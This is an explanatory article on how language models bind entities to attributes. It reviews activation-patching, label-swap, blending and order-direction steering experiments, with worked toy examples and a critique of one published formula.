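# The binding subspace in language models and the order information it carries

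## How a language model marks which attribute belongs to which entity

In research on language models, binding means a model's record of which attribute belongs to which entity in the text it is reading. If a passage puts Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the model has to link Bob to Thailand, because registering the four names alone would not let it work out which country Bob is in. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in perception, where a person who sees a green square and a blue circle has to keep each colour with its own shape.

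Experiments since 2023 suggest that language models use labels to mark which attribute belongs to which entity. The model adds a label to its internal representation of each name and each country, and the labels for Bob and Thailand match. Each label is a list of numbers that lies in a small region of the space of all such lists, called the binding subspace. Much of the variation within this region reflects whether a pair comes first, second or third.

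### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently; one version of Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Just as a list of two numbers gives a point on a plane and a list of three gives a point in three-dimensional space, researchers treat an activation with thousands of numbers as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and describe directions and distances in that space.

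Each layer contains an attention step, in which the vector at one token takes in information only from earlier tokens. The activation at "Thailand" can therefore contain information about the earlier token "Bob", but not vice versa. The model turns its final vector at the last token of the prompt into a probability for every possible next token.

A language model learns during training that Paris is the capital of France and stores this in its weights, the numbers that stay the same whatever the prompt. If the information that Alice lives in France appears only in the prompt, the model has to store it in its activations.

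### The binding task and activation patching

The label hypothesis comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. In their main task the text states that "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and then places Bob in the capital of Thailand in the same words. A question follows, such as which city Bob lives in, and the prompt breaks off just where the city's name should come. The right continuation is "Bangkok". The model has to find Bob's country and then recall its capital. Every name and every country is a single token, which gives each of them a definite place in the activations. (The token right after a name turned out to carry binding information too, so edits to a name cover both.)

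To find out what an activation contributes, researchers change it and observe the effect on the output. In the standard form of this technique, activation patching, they save activations from a run on one input and write them over the corresponding activations during a run on another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The technique is also called interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with three runs. In the first, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". In the second, it completes one about the Colosseum with "Rome". In the third, it reads the Colosseum sentence again, but with one activation copied in from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers.

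Feng and Steinhardt apply this to the capitals. Suppose the source text is about Carol in Italy and David in Japan. They replace the activations at "France" in the text about Alice and Bob with those at "Italy", at all layers. They freeze the activations at the other context tokens, so the model cannot recompute its representation of Bob from the altered country, and any change in the answers comes from the one item replaced. The model now favours Rome when asked about Alice and still favours Bangkok when asked about Bob. When they also replace "Alice" with "Carol", the model favours Rome when asked about Carol and is split roughly evenly over the candidates when asked about Alice.

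They call this property factorizability, meaning that the information about each item sits at that item's own token and can be exchanged separately. Italy belonged to Carol in its original text. If its activation had contained "belongs to Carol", the model should not have linked Italy to Alice after the move. Carol and Alice have in common only that each was the first person in her text, so whatever ties a country to a person must be something that first pairs share from one text to the next. It could be their position in the text, although the model's answers also hold up in a test that swaps token positions.

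### The additive code

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label that does not depend on who or what is in it. The activation at a name encodes the name and the label, and the activation at a country encodes the country and the label. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his. They then make the simplest assumption about how content and label combine, which is addition:

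entity activation = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute activation = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) is a content vector for the entity e (Alice, wherever she appears), f_A(a) is a content vector for the attribute a, and k is the number of the pair, counting from 1 (the original paper counts from 0). Each pair has two binding vectors, b_E(k) for the entity and b_A(k) for the attribute, which need not be equal. b_E(2) and b_A(2) match in the sense that the model treats them as belonging together.

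Nobody can read a binding vector directly off an activation, because the activation is only the sum. If one took some fixed vector c away from every binding vector on the attribute side and added it to every content vector there, all the activations would stay exactly as they were. The data therefore cannot settle where content ends and label begins. They do settle the difference between two labels, since c drops out of it. For one and the same country in place k and in place 1,

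[f_A(a) + b_A(k)] − [f_A(a) + b_A(1)] = b_A(k) − b_A(1).

The content cancels, leaving the difference vector, written Δ_A(k) for attributes and Δ_E(k) for entities. In practice, one takes many texts with random countries and subtracts the average activation at the first country from the average activation at the k-th. The same country doesn't have to appear in both places, because over enough texts the average content is the same in both and cancels. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the activation at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the question, where the part that cancels is an offset common to all questions about one text.

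An example with two-dimensional vectors shows what a difference vector can do. The numbers are invented.

| Country | Content | Label | Activation | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (first pair) | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (6, 2) | (8, 3) |
| Thailand (second pair) | (2, 6) | (3, 2) | (5, 8) | (3, 7) |

An experimenter sees only the activations, not the labels. A second text, which mentions Thailand first and France second, would give (3, 7) for Thailand and (8, 3) for France. The average over the two texts is (4.5, 4.5) for the country mentioned first and (6.5, 5.5) for the country mentioned second. The difference vector is therefore (2, 1), which equals the second label minus the first.

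Now we return to the original text, add (2, 1) to the activation at France and subtract it from the activation at Thailand. France becomes (8, 3), the activation it has in second place, and Thailand becomes (3, 7), the activation it has in first place. The text is unchanged, but Alice's label now matches Thailand's and Bob's matches France's. If the hypothesis is right, the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

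### The label-swap experiment

Feng and Steinhardt made this edit in LLaMA-30b on texts with two pairs. They swapped the labels of the two countries, then those of the two people, then both at once, and repeated all three edits with vectors of the same length in random directions. They measured accuracy on 100 texts, always against what the text states. The model tends to favour the country nearer the question, whichever person the question names. To correct for this, they subtracted the typical log probability for each place in the list before comparing the two candidates.

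| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the attribute labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the entity labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors, attributes | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, entities | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near zero means that the model almost always gives the other person's city. If the edit had simply destroyed the binding, the model would have guessed between the two candidates, and accuracy would have been near one half. Each exchange reverses the answers when made alone, but the two cancel when made together, as expected if the answer depends only on whether the label on a name matches the label on a country. The random vectors show that not every edit of this size upsets the model. In a space of thousands of dimensions,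 a random direction is almost perpendicular to the few directions that carry the label, so an edit along it hardly changes the label.

The exchange also works when the answer requires a further step of reasoning. In a harder version, the question adds a list of facts such as "the person living in Paris likes tan", and the model has to name Alice's favourite colour. LLaMA-65b, a larger model, has accuracies of 0.73 and 0.79 on the two questions without any edit. Exchanging the labels on one side lowers them to between 0.24 and 0.28, and exchanging both restores them to 0.71 and 0.77. The low scores are again about what a complete exchange would produce, since a model that picks the right one of two answers 73 percent of the time picks the other 27 percent of the time. In statements with three terms, such as a name, a country and a hobby, the edit works almost perfectly whichever term the model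 has to give.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) later applied the label edit to small networks trained from scratch. The networks learned five-token sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall" (the actual tokens were arbitrary). At the final, repeated name, Li and Webb subtracted the average vector for one pair and added the average for the other, testing the edit on names that had played no part in the averages. The answer switched every time, both in a transformer, the design that language models use, and in a plain network without attention. With less varied training data, the switch succeeded less often. Networks seem to learn the code because the task rewards it, and they don't need attention to do so.

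Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, adapted the edit to texts in which objects change boxes. When told to swap two boxes' contents, the Gemma and Llama models they tested appear to keep the original labels and redirect the lookup only when they reach the question. Editing the label inside the relevant attention components shifted the models' attention to the corresponding object.

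Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which binding works differently than in their original experiment. The prompt assigns the letters A and C to "Negative" and "Positive" and then asks for the letter that fits a film review. LLaMA-30b could not do this, but tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, could. They took a second prompt with the two letters exchanged and copied only its activations at the end of each option word into the first. The option words were the same and in the same order in both prompts, so under the label account the answers should not have changed, but they switched almost completely. The activation at the option word must have contained the letter itself, which they call direct binding.

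The early work also used lists of only two or three pairs and asked only for the last item in each pair, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) note in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They find that models use additional mechanisms for longer lists. The swap experiment is strong evidence for an additive label in short lists of simple statements, but it does not fully explain how models retrieve facts from a long document.

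### Subspaces and the tools for finding them

A linear combination of vectors is the result of multiplying each one by a number and adding the results, such as twice one vector minus half of another. All the linear combinations of a set of vectors form a subspace. One vector gives a line through the origin, and two that don't lie on the same line give a plane. A subspace can have only two or three dimensions even when the full space has several thousand. The claim that binding vectors occupy a subspace means that a few directions are enough to describe all of them, and that the model doesn't use the others when it compares labels.

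*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses two statistical methods to find such directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a table of activations with one row for each example and finds the direction along which the rows spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Partial least squares (PLS) also takes a number to predict for each row, such as the item's place in the list, and looks for the direction along which the activations vary most closely together with that number.

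PCA and PLS can give quite different directions. In the toy example above there are four activations, one for each country in each place. PCA picks a direction that runs almost exactly from France to Thailand, because the countries differ more than the labels do. PLS, given the place numbers 1 and 2, picks the direction (2, 1), which is the difference vector. PCA isn't given the place numbers, so when its leading direction on real activations is order, order must be a large source of variation there. PLS can pick out order even where it accounts for little of the variation. But among thousands of dimensions some direction will fit a small sample by chance, so a PLS result means little until someone has checked it on fresh examples.

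### What the swap leaves open

The swap experiment tried only measured difference vectors, which work, and random directions, which have no effect. It does not settle whether half a difference vector, or a mixture of two, would also serve as a label. Feng and Steinhardt explored this question by blending difference vectors.

The swap also doesn't show what the labels encode. They could be arbitrary tags, or they could record that Alice came first and Bob second. Dai and colleagues observe that in a list where each person has one country, a pair's number is the same as its place in the order of mention. The count of tokens from the start of the text rises with both. A difference vector is an average of second items minus an average of first items, so it includes any consistent difference between them, whether in tag, order of mention or distance from the start of the text.

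## Do blended and extended binding vectors still work?

In the label-swap experiment, every item ended up with a label that the model had produced for some other item. This leaves open whether the labels form a discrete set, where a point halfway between two labels means nothing, or come from a continuous range, where the halfway point might also work as a label. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by giving two pairs labels they had constructed themselves and checking whether the model could still keep the pairs apart.

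### The erase-and-add procedure

They used the capitals task with two pairs, such as Alice in France and Bob in Thailand. To save computation, they ran it on LLaMA-13b, a smaller model than the one in the swap experiment. Because they could measure only differences between labels, they couldn't set each label to a chosen value, so they made the two pairs' labels equal and then added a chosen offset to each pair.

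To make the labels equal, they subtracted Δ_E(2) from the activation at "Bob" and Δ_A(2) from the activation at "Thailand". If the additive code is right, Bob's label becomes

b_E(2) − [b_E(2) − b_E(1)] = b_E(1),

which is Alice's label, and Thailand's label becomes the same as France's. The activations still contain both names and both countries, but nothing ties either country to either person. Accuracy falls to chance, which is one half with two candidates.

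The offsets come from texts with three pairs. Such texts yield two difference vectors on each side, Δ(2) and Δ(3). Multiplying them by two numbers, η and ν, and adding the results gives a candidate offset:

h_E(η, ν) = η Δ_E(2) + ν Δ_E(3)

h_A(η, ν) = η Δ_A(2) + ν Δ_A(3)

The experimenter picks one pair of numbers, (η₁, ν₁), for Alice and France and another, (η₂, ν₂), for Bob and Thailand. With Z standing for the activation at each word, the complete edit is:

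- Alice: Z → Z + h_E(η₁, ν₁)
- France: Z → Z + h_A(η₁, ν₁)
- Bob: Z → Z − Δ_E(2) + h_E(η₂, ν₂)
- Thailand: Z → Z − Δ_A(2) + h_A(η₂, ν₂)

The model then answers a question about each person. If it again places Alice in Paris and Bob in Bangkok, Feng and Steinhardt count the two new labels as valid.

Writing out the difference vectors shows what the new labels are. On either side, the label of a pair with coefficients (η, ν) is

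b(1) + η [b(2) − b(1)] + ν [b(3) − b(1)] = (1 − η − ν) b(1) + η b(2) + ν b(3).

The three weights always add up to 1, so every candidate lies in the plane through the three original labels. It lies inside the triangle those labels form, or on its edge, if no weight is negative, and outside the triangle otherwise. Feng and Steinhardt describe their result as about linear combinations of labels, but the procedure covers only combinations whose weights sum to 1. It could not test twice b(2), for example, because nobody knows b(2) itself.

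With coefficients (0, 0) for the first pair and (1, 0) for the second, the edit restores the activations to what they were before the erasure. With (1, 0) for the first and (0, 0) for the second, it swaps the labels on both sides, which left the answers almost unchanged in the swap experiment.

### Three settings worked by hand

The invented numbers from the earlier example show what the procedure does to the country activations. The first label was (1, 1) and the second was (3, 2). Let the third be (2, 4). The difference vectors are then Δ_A(2) = (2, 1) and Δ_A(3) = (1, 3). As before, subtracting (2, 1) from Thailand's activation replaces its second label with the first and leaves (3, 7).

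To give Thailand a label halfway between the second and the third, we set η₂ = ν₂ = 0.5, which gives the offset (1.5, 2). Thailand's activation becomes (4.5, 9), and its label becomes (2.5, 3). France keeps the first label. For the names, we use the same coefficients for Bob as for Thailand, but apply them to Δ_E(2) and Δ_E(3). The table includes two more settings.

| Setting | First pair (η₁, ν₁) | Second pair (η₂, ν₂) | Country labels | Distance between them | What Feng and Steinhardt report for this kind |
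|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway blend of labels 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) and (2.5, 3) | 2.50 | High accuracy if the labels are far enough apart |
| Negative coefficient | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) and (−1, 0) | 2.24 | High accuracy if the labels are far enough apart |
| Nearly equal labels | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.5) | (2.5, 3) and (2.3, 2.9) | 0.22 | Accuracy close to 50 percent |

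For comparison, the original first and second labels are 2.24 apart. In the setting with the negative coefficient, the weights on the three labels are 2, −1 and 0. The new label is then as far from the first label as the second is, but in the opposite direction, and no text in this example would give a country that label.

The blend (2.5, 3) appears twice in the table. It should work when paired with the first label and fail when paired with its close neighbour, so in this test only a pair of labels can be valid or invalid.

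Feng and Steinhardt map the model's accuracy. Each map fixes the first pair's label at one point and shows the accuracy as the second pair's label varies across a grid. Accuracy is close to 50 percent when the second label is near the fixed point and consistently high when it is far away, including at points outside the triangle. They state no cut-off distance and summarize blends and extensions as "often" valid.

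As in the swap experiment, the direction of the difference matters, not only the distance. In a related test on texts with three pairs, adding back the measured difference vectors after erasing the labels gave an accuracy of 0.88. Adding back randomly oriented vectors instead gave 0.31, where guessing would give 0.33.

### From separation to a notion of distance

The maps show low accuracy around whichever label the experimenters fixed and high accuracy farther out. If the model used a codebook, accuracy would instead be high near the three original labels and low everywhere else. Feng and Steinhardt take the observed pattern as evidence that the binding subspace has a metric, or distance, because the model can easily tell labels apart when they are far from each other but not when they are close.

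Readers can't measure such distances directly on the maps, though. In the caption, the first label is the common origin of two arrows, the second is the end of a horizontal arrow and the third is the end of a diagonal one. If the axes were simply η and ν, the third label would be directly above the first, so the axes are apparently something else, and the caption gives no units. Each point on a map also stands for two offsets, one for a name and one for a country. The three name labels may form a triangle of a different shape from the three country labels, in which case no single drawing could be to scale for both. The maps do support the comparison between near and far.

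Zhou works out how accuracy would depend on distance in a simple model of retrieval. Zhou calls the activation at the last token of the prompt the query state. Part of it is a fact address, which specifies the fact in question by its order of mention. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction disturbs this state, and that the model returns the fact whose address is nearest. It makes a mistake when the noise carries the state more than halfway to another address. With only two facts, whose addresses are a distance d apart, the probability of a correct answer is

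P(correct) = Φ(d / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.5 when d is zero, 0.84 when d is 2σ and 0.98 when d is 4σ. Labels on names and countries are not the same thing as fact addresses, but a curve of this shape would produce what Feng and Steinhardt saw, with guessing at close range and reliable answers beyond it.

In lists of four, six and eight facts, Zhou pushed the query state towards a chosen fact by adding an ordinal vector, which is the average change in that state when the question moves from one fact to another. The lists give 54 fact addresses across Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Within each model, an address's distance from its nearest neighbour accounts for 82 percent of the variation in how often the push produced the chosen fact. This is a correlation, and something else about coming first could contribute to it, because the first fact in a list is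 both far from its neighbours and easy to reach. Feng and Steinhardt set the distances themselves, so their evidence for a causal link is stronger, but they used only two pairs.

### Attention as the source of the distance

Feng and Steinhardt conjecture that the distance comes from attention. A transformer's attention step consists of several units called heads. Each head multiplies the activation at the current token by one matrix to get a query vector, and the activation at each available token by another matrix to get a key vector. The dot product of a query and a key is a score, and the head takes in more information from tokens with higher scores. Leaving aside adjustments for position, the score for two activations u and v is

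(W_Q u) · (W_K v) = uᵀ M v, with M = W_Qᵀ W_K.

Feng and Steinhardt call this a quadratic form and speculate that some heads use it to compare labels.

A product of this kind is not a distance. It grows when either vector gets longer, and nothing guarantees that it is largest for the matching label. A short calculation shows why it could still behave like a distance in this experiment. Let u₁ and u₂ be the labels on the two names and v₁ and v₂ the labels on the two countries, and assume that a name's label reaches the end of the prompt unchanged. The score for person i and country j is then u_iᵀ M v_j. Feng and Steinhardt's accuracy measure corrects for any general preference for one country, which in this simplified setting means subtracting each country's average score over the two questions. After that, the right country beats the wrong one by

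½ (u₁ − u₂)ᵀ M (v₁ − v₂),

and the margin is the same whichever person the question names.

This expression depends only on the differences between labels. Moving both pairs' labels together across the plane doesn't change the margin, which would explain why labels outside the triangle work as well as labels inside it. If the two labels on either side coincide, the margin is zero and the model can only guess. Doubling the gap on both sides quadruples the margin. The formula also fits the swap experiment. Exchanging the labels on one side changes the sign of the margin and reverses the answers, while exchanging them on both sides leaves the sign unchanged.

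For this to work everywhere in the plane, M has to give a positive margin for gaps between labels in every direction. Otherwise, the model would confuse labels separated in some direction, even if they were far apart. Consistently high accuracy at long range suggests that this doesn't happen in the plane Feng and Steinhardt tested.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) estimated a matrix that plays the role of M for the whole of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They erased labels by blending them, adding half a difference vector to the first pair and subtracting half from the second so that both ended up at the midpoint. This worked better in practice than moving one pair's labels onto the other's.

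Next they add a vector x to the first name and subtract it from the second, and do the same with a vector y for the two countries. In the 2023 experiment a name and its country always received the same coefficients. Here x and y can be anything. Let F(x, y) be the probability of the correct country, averaged over the two questions. With no perturbation the model guesses, so F(0, 0) = 0.5. If x changes and y stays at zero, the names have different labels but the countries still have the same one, so the model should go on guessing. The same holds if only y changes. The simplest term that can raise F above one half therefore involves both vectors:

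F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀ H y.

Feng and colleagues compute H, the matrix of mixed second derivatives of F, from 20 short texts with two pairs each. A direction on the name side matches a direction on the country side if moving along both together makes the right answer more likely.

They then kept the directions in which H is strongest. In texts with three pairs, swapping two items' activations along the top 50 of 5,120 directions was enough to swap their labels. This worked even when the swap involved the third pair, although H came only from texts with two pairs. For comparison, they trained a search procedure to find directions that swap the first two labels. The directions it found swapped those labels but not the second and third. The directions from H seem to be ones the model uses for labels in general, as expected if labels are points in a shared space.

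Feng and colleagues had less success using these directions to measure closeness. They built a similarity score that should be high for two tokens with the same label and low otherwise. It grouped names with their countries correctly in texts with two pairs. With three pairs, it did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though exchanging those two labels changed the model's answers as intended. The model can evidently tell the labels apart, so the problem is in the score. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 directions are unrelated to binding, or that the directions miss part of the binding subspace.

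In their results, the 50 directions worked better than the plane spanned by the measured difference vectors for exchanging the second and third labels. One explanation they offer is that averaged difference vectors contain systematic errors that contribute nothing to binding. The blends in the original 2023 experiment consist entirely of averaged difference vectors, so part of each offset's length may not affect binding. This is another reason not to equate ordinary distance in activation space with the distance that matters for telling labels apart.

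*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates the part of the query and key vectors that reflects the order in which groups of items appear, and finds it among the leading principal components of both. Oh and Demberg's label edits, which redirected attention, also acted directly on the queries and keys of selected heads. Order information is therefore present in the queries and keys, where the conjecture needs it. A full test of the conjecture would vary the distance between two labels in small steps and check whether the scores of particular heads change accordingly.

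### What a blended label stands for

The erase-and-add test shows whether the model can tell two labels apart, but not which of the original labels a blend resembles. If the three labels were evenly spaced along a line, the midpoint of the first and third would be the second label, and the model should treat an item with that label as belonging to the second pair. In the invented example, where the labels form a triangle, the midpoint is (1.5, 2.5), which is 1.58 away from each of the three, so it is no closer to one label than to the others. In both cases, the midpoint could be far enough from the first label to pass the test.

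A direct test would use a text with three name-country pairs, replace one name's label with the midpoint of the first and third name labels, and leave the country labels unchanged. If the model reliably answered with the second country, the labels would behave like positions on a scale. If its answers were split between the first and third countries, or spread over all three, the labels would behave more like the corners of a triangle. Feng and Steinhardt did not run this test, and their finding that blends work is compatible with either result.

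The original test is also lenient because it uses only two pairs. Once the erasure has produced a tie, any usable difference between the labels is enough to break it, and there is no third label that a blend could be confused with. In a longer list, a blend could be far from one label and very close to another. The maps also cover just one plane, one task and one model. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier techniques could not identify the binding subspace itself or show how name labels and country labels are geometrically related. The maps show only that one two-dimensional slice of that subspace is continuous.

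A gradual change in average accuracy doesn't prove that the model's response is continuous within a single text. Accuracy is the share of correct answers across many texts, so 75 percent could mean that the model slightly favours the right city in most texts, or that the labels work perfectly in half of the texts and not at all in the rest.

Most later edits, such as those by Li and Webb, don't test this because they replace one whole label with another. Zhou likewise moves the query state by a full step from one fact to another. Dai and colleagues showed in 2024 that stepping along an order direction changes which attribute the model gives. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) came closest to sweeping through intermediate points, in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. They moved attribute activations gradually across a plane and found that the score of each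 answer falls off smoothly from a central point, with boundaries where the model's answer switches.

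## A direction in the activations that encodes order

If binding labels are positions on a scale, the first, second and third pairs should lie in order along some direction in activation space. Shifting an item's activation along that direction should then move the model's answers through the list in the same order. In 2024, Dai and colleagues found such a direction, working mainly with Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model.

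### Finding the order direction

Each text lists seven objects in seven boxes. In one, the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M, the map in Box H, the coat in Box L, the string in Box T, the watch in Box E and the meat in Box F. The prompt ends with "Box Z contains the", and the correct next word is "coffee".

Feng and Steinhardt edited activations at the names and countries in the text. Dai and colleagues instead studied the activation at the box's letter in the question (here, the second "Z"). The letter alone doesn't determine the box's place in the list, since Box E comes sixth in this text and fifth in another. If the activation at the second "Z" varies with the order index, attention must have brought that information from the list.

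They collected these activations from 1,000 texts, ran PCA separately for each layer and plotted the first two components. In middle layers such as layer 8, boxes with the same order index cluster together regardless of their letters, and the clusters are arranged along one component in the order the boxes are mentioned. In the other layers, the clusters are mixed together. Order is therefore a major source of variation in the middle-layer activations.

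*Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), the preprint of the same study, identified this component as the binding label itself. The published version claims, more cautiously, that the component encodes order and that changing it changes which object the model assigns to the box.

Two other methods give nearly the same result as PCA. PLS, which unlike PCA uses the order index, finds a first direction that predicts the index almost perfectly, and the first PCA component predicts it about as well. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that are statistically independent, which is stricter than PCA's requirement that they be uncorrelated. The ICA plot resembles the PCA plot, and edits based on ICA have similar effects on the answers. But all three methods look for straight directions in the same kind of activations,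 so their agreement can't rule out that order is encoded along a curve.

### Steering the answer in steps

A direction that predicts the order index perfectly may still have no effect on the model's answer. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, gives an example from Qwen3-14B. In prompts about up to six people with different drinks, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) identified a person's place in the list 98 percent of the time. But swapping the activations along the probes' three main directions between two people's names had no effect on the answer at any layer tested. The same swap in a different three-dimensional subspace, trained directly for this purpose, switched the answer in 86 percent of new prompts.

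Dai and colleagues therefore edited the activation and observed the answer. They always asked about the first box in the list and used the formula

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv).

Here x is the activation at the letter in the question. B extracts the coordinates of x on the two principal components, and Bᵀ turns coordinates back into a full activation vector. β is the number of steps, from 0 to 6, v is the size of one step, and α scales the edit. For Llama2-7B, v = 2.5 and α = 3.0, so each further step adds 7.5 units along the order direction. The second component stays at a fixed value.

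They first tried the edit at every layer on a separate set of texts. Layers 7 to 15 were sensitive to it, layer 8 the most, so they used layer 8. The list comes before the question, so an edit in the question can't alter the list's activations, only what the model retrieves from them.

In the Box Z text, one step changes the answer from "coffee" to "stone". Two and three steps both give "map", and four, five and six give "string", "watch" and "meat". The answers follow the order of the list, but "coat" never appears.

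They repeated the experiment on 1,000 texts for each of six relations. In one relation, an object was in a box. In the other five, a named person sold, applied, moved, brought or pushed an object. The combinations were random, such as Daniel applying a fog, so that the model could not guess the answer from general knowledge.

The first measure is the logit difference, which is a token's logit after the edit minus its logit before. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The original answer's score falls as the number of steps increases. Every other object's score rises and then falls, peaking when the number of steps roughly equals the object's distance from the first one. For example, the score of the object three places after the first peaks at three steps. The fifth object's score rises by about 5 logits at its peak,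 which multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to any token whose score hasn't changed.

The second measure is the share of texts in which the model gives each answer. As the number of steps grows, the most common answer moves down the list, and at three steps it is the fourth object.

The study also prints 108 edited answers from 18 individual texts. In 88 of these, the answer is exactly as many places down the list as there were steps. The other 20 are all one place off, and the answers never move back up the list from one step to the next. Half of the misses occur at five steps, where the answer is usually the last object, reached one step too soon. These texts are illustrations, so 88 out of 108 is not an estimate of overall accuracy.

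### Why some answers repeat and others never appear

Dai and colleagues attribute the repeats and skips to the width of the clusters. Each order index occupies a range of values along the direction. The answer stays the same if a step leaves the activation within its current range, and the model skips an object if the step carries the activation across a whole range.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the Box Z answers. It measures coordinates in steps and assumes that the model treats those below 1.0 as first place, with second through seventh place starting at 1.0, 2.0, 3.5, 4.3, 5.3 and 6.3. The table tracks two activations that start at slightly different points in the first-place range.

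| Steps | Coordinate, starting at 0.4 | Answer | Coordinate, starting at 0.6 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | coffee | 0.6 | coffee |
| 1 | 1.4 | stone | 1.6 | stone |
| 2 | 2.4 | map | 2.6 | map |
| 3 | 3.4 | map | 3.6 | coat |
| 4 | 4.4 | string | 4.6 | string |
| 5 | 5.4 | watch | 5.6 | watch |
| 6 | 6.4 | meat | 6.6 | meat |

The first activation gives the sequence seen in the Box Z text. The range for "map" is wider than one step, so two steps can land in it, whereas the range for "coat" is narrower, so a step can skip it. The second activation starts only 0.2 further along and reaches every object in turn. The last range has no upper limit, so once the coordinate enters it, further steps change nothing. This would explain the early jumps to the last object if the later ranges are narrower than a step.

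The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The ranges come from plots of unedited activations, and the study does not measure the coordinates at which the answer switches. A repeat could also have other causes, such as a slight general bias toward the word "map" over "coat" that decides the answer near a boundary. Taking much smaller steps in a single text would show where each switch occurs, and exchanging the two words would show whether that location depends on the words.

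### A problem with the printed formula

At zero steps the edit should leave the order coordinate alone, but the printed formula changes it. Let s be the original coordinate. The edited coordinate is then

s* = s + α(s + βv) = (1 + α)s + αβv.

With α = 3.0 and v = 2.5, the coordinate becomes 4s + 7.5β. At zero steps this is four times its original value s, whereas a simple shift, s + 7.5β, would leave it unchanged. Setting the second component to a fixed value can also change the activation at zero steps.

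Under the printed formula, two activations that start 1 unit apart end up 4 units apart, which is more than half a step. Activations from different texts would then be much more scattered, and the edit itself would cause some of the repeats and skips. Dai and colleagues describe the edit in prose as adding steps to the original coordinate, which fits the simple shift, but they print the same formula again in a short 2025 version of the study. Their released code would show which edit produced the published curves.

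Their later work gives a reason to take the problem seriously. In 2026, Dai and colleagues deliberately disturbed activations by adding a multiple of each one's own component in the binding subspace, which is the form the old formula takes at zero steps. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell as the multiple grew, while the same kind of edit in a random subspace had little or no effect. To move an activation to a chosen point in that study, they used the target coordinates minus the current ones, so the edit is zero when the activation is already there.

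### Steering with averaged differences

The main finding doesn't depend on the doubtful formula, because Dai and colleagues also tested a second kind of edit. They computed the average difference in coordinates between the k-th box and the first,

s(1→k) = average of (Bx_k − Bx_1),

and added it to the activation at the first box's letter:

x* = x + α Bᵀ s(1→k).

This is the difference vector from the label-swap experiment, but measured in the question and keeping only the part that lies in the two-component subspace. For k = 1 the vector is zero, so the edit leaves the activation unchanged.

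The results resemble those of the stepwise edit. For example, adding the vector for the fourth box raises the fourth object's score and makes the model answer with that object more often. The edit uses α = 1.25, which overshoots the average position of the target box by a quarter of the distance. This value may have been chosen because the rest of the activation still marks the box as the first, so the edit has to outweigh it.

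*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that experiments of this kind can mislead, because an edit within a subspace can have the intended effect on the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when a direction combines two components, one that varies with the property of interest but doesn't affect the answer, and another that is normally almost constant but would change the answer if it moved. An edit along that direction moves both.

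This problem is less likely to affect the order direction than a direction trained to change the model's answers, like the one in jackransome's second experiment. PCA selects directions by how much the activations vary on their own, so a component that hardly varies contributes very little to the leading directions. The answers also move through the list in order as the edit gets larger, which makes an accidental route less likely because it would have to produce the same sequence. Neither argument shows which parts of the model use the direction.

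### Positions on a scale or corners of a shape

The erase-and-add experiment did not show whether a label between the first and the third would act as the second. The stepwise edit gives some evidence that it would. Its steps lie on one straight line, and along that line the second object's peak comes between the first object's starting point and the third object's peak. This is expected if the labels are positions on a scale. If they were arranged like the corners of a triangle, a straight path from the first label to the third need not pass near the second.

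This conclusion holds whichever version of the formula was used, because consecutive steps are 7.5 units apart along the same direction in both. The averaged differences don't support the conclusion, since each leads directly to one box's average position and would work just as well if the positions were corners.

The evidence also concerns the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt blended labels in the text. A model might use an ordered scale to specify which item to retrieve and still store the items' own labels in some other arrangement.

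The direction needn't contain all the order information. Zhou finds that the changes in the query state between questions about n facts lie in a shared subspace of at most n − 1 dimensions, or up to six dimensions for a list of seven facts. Ordinal vectors also add up, so the change from the first fact to the second plus the change from the second to the third equals the change from the first to the third. Both this additivity and a coordinate that rises with the order index are compatible with points on a line or on a curve.

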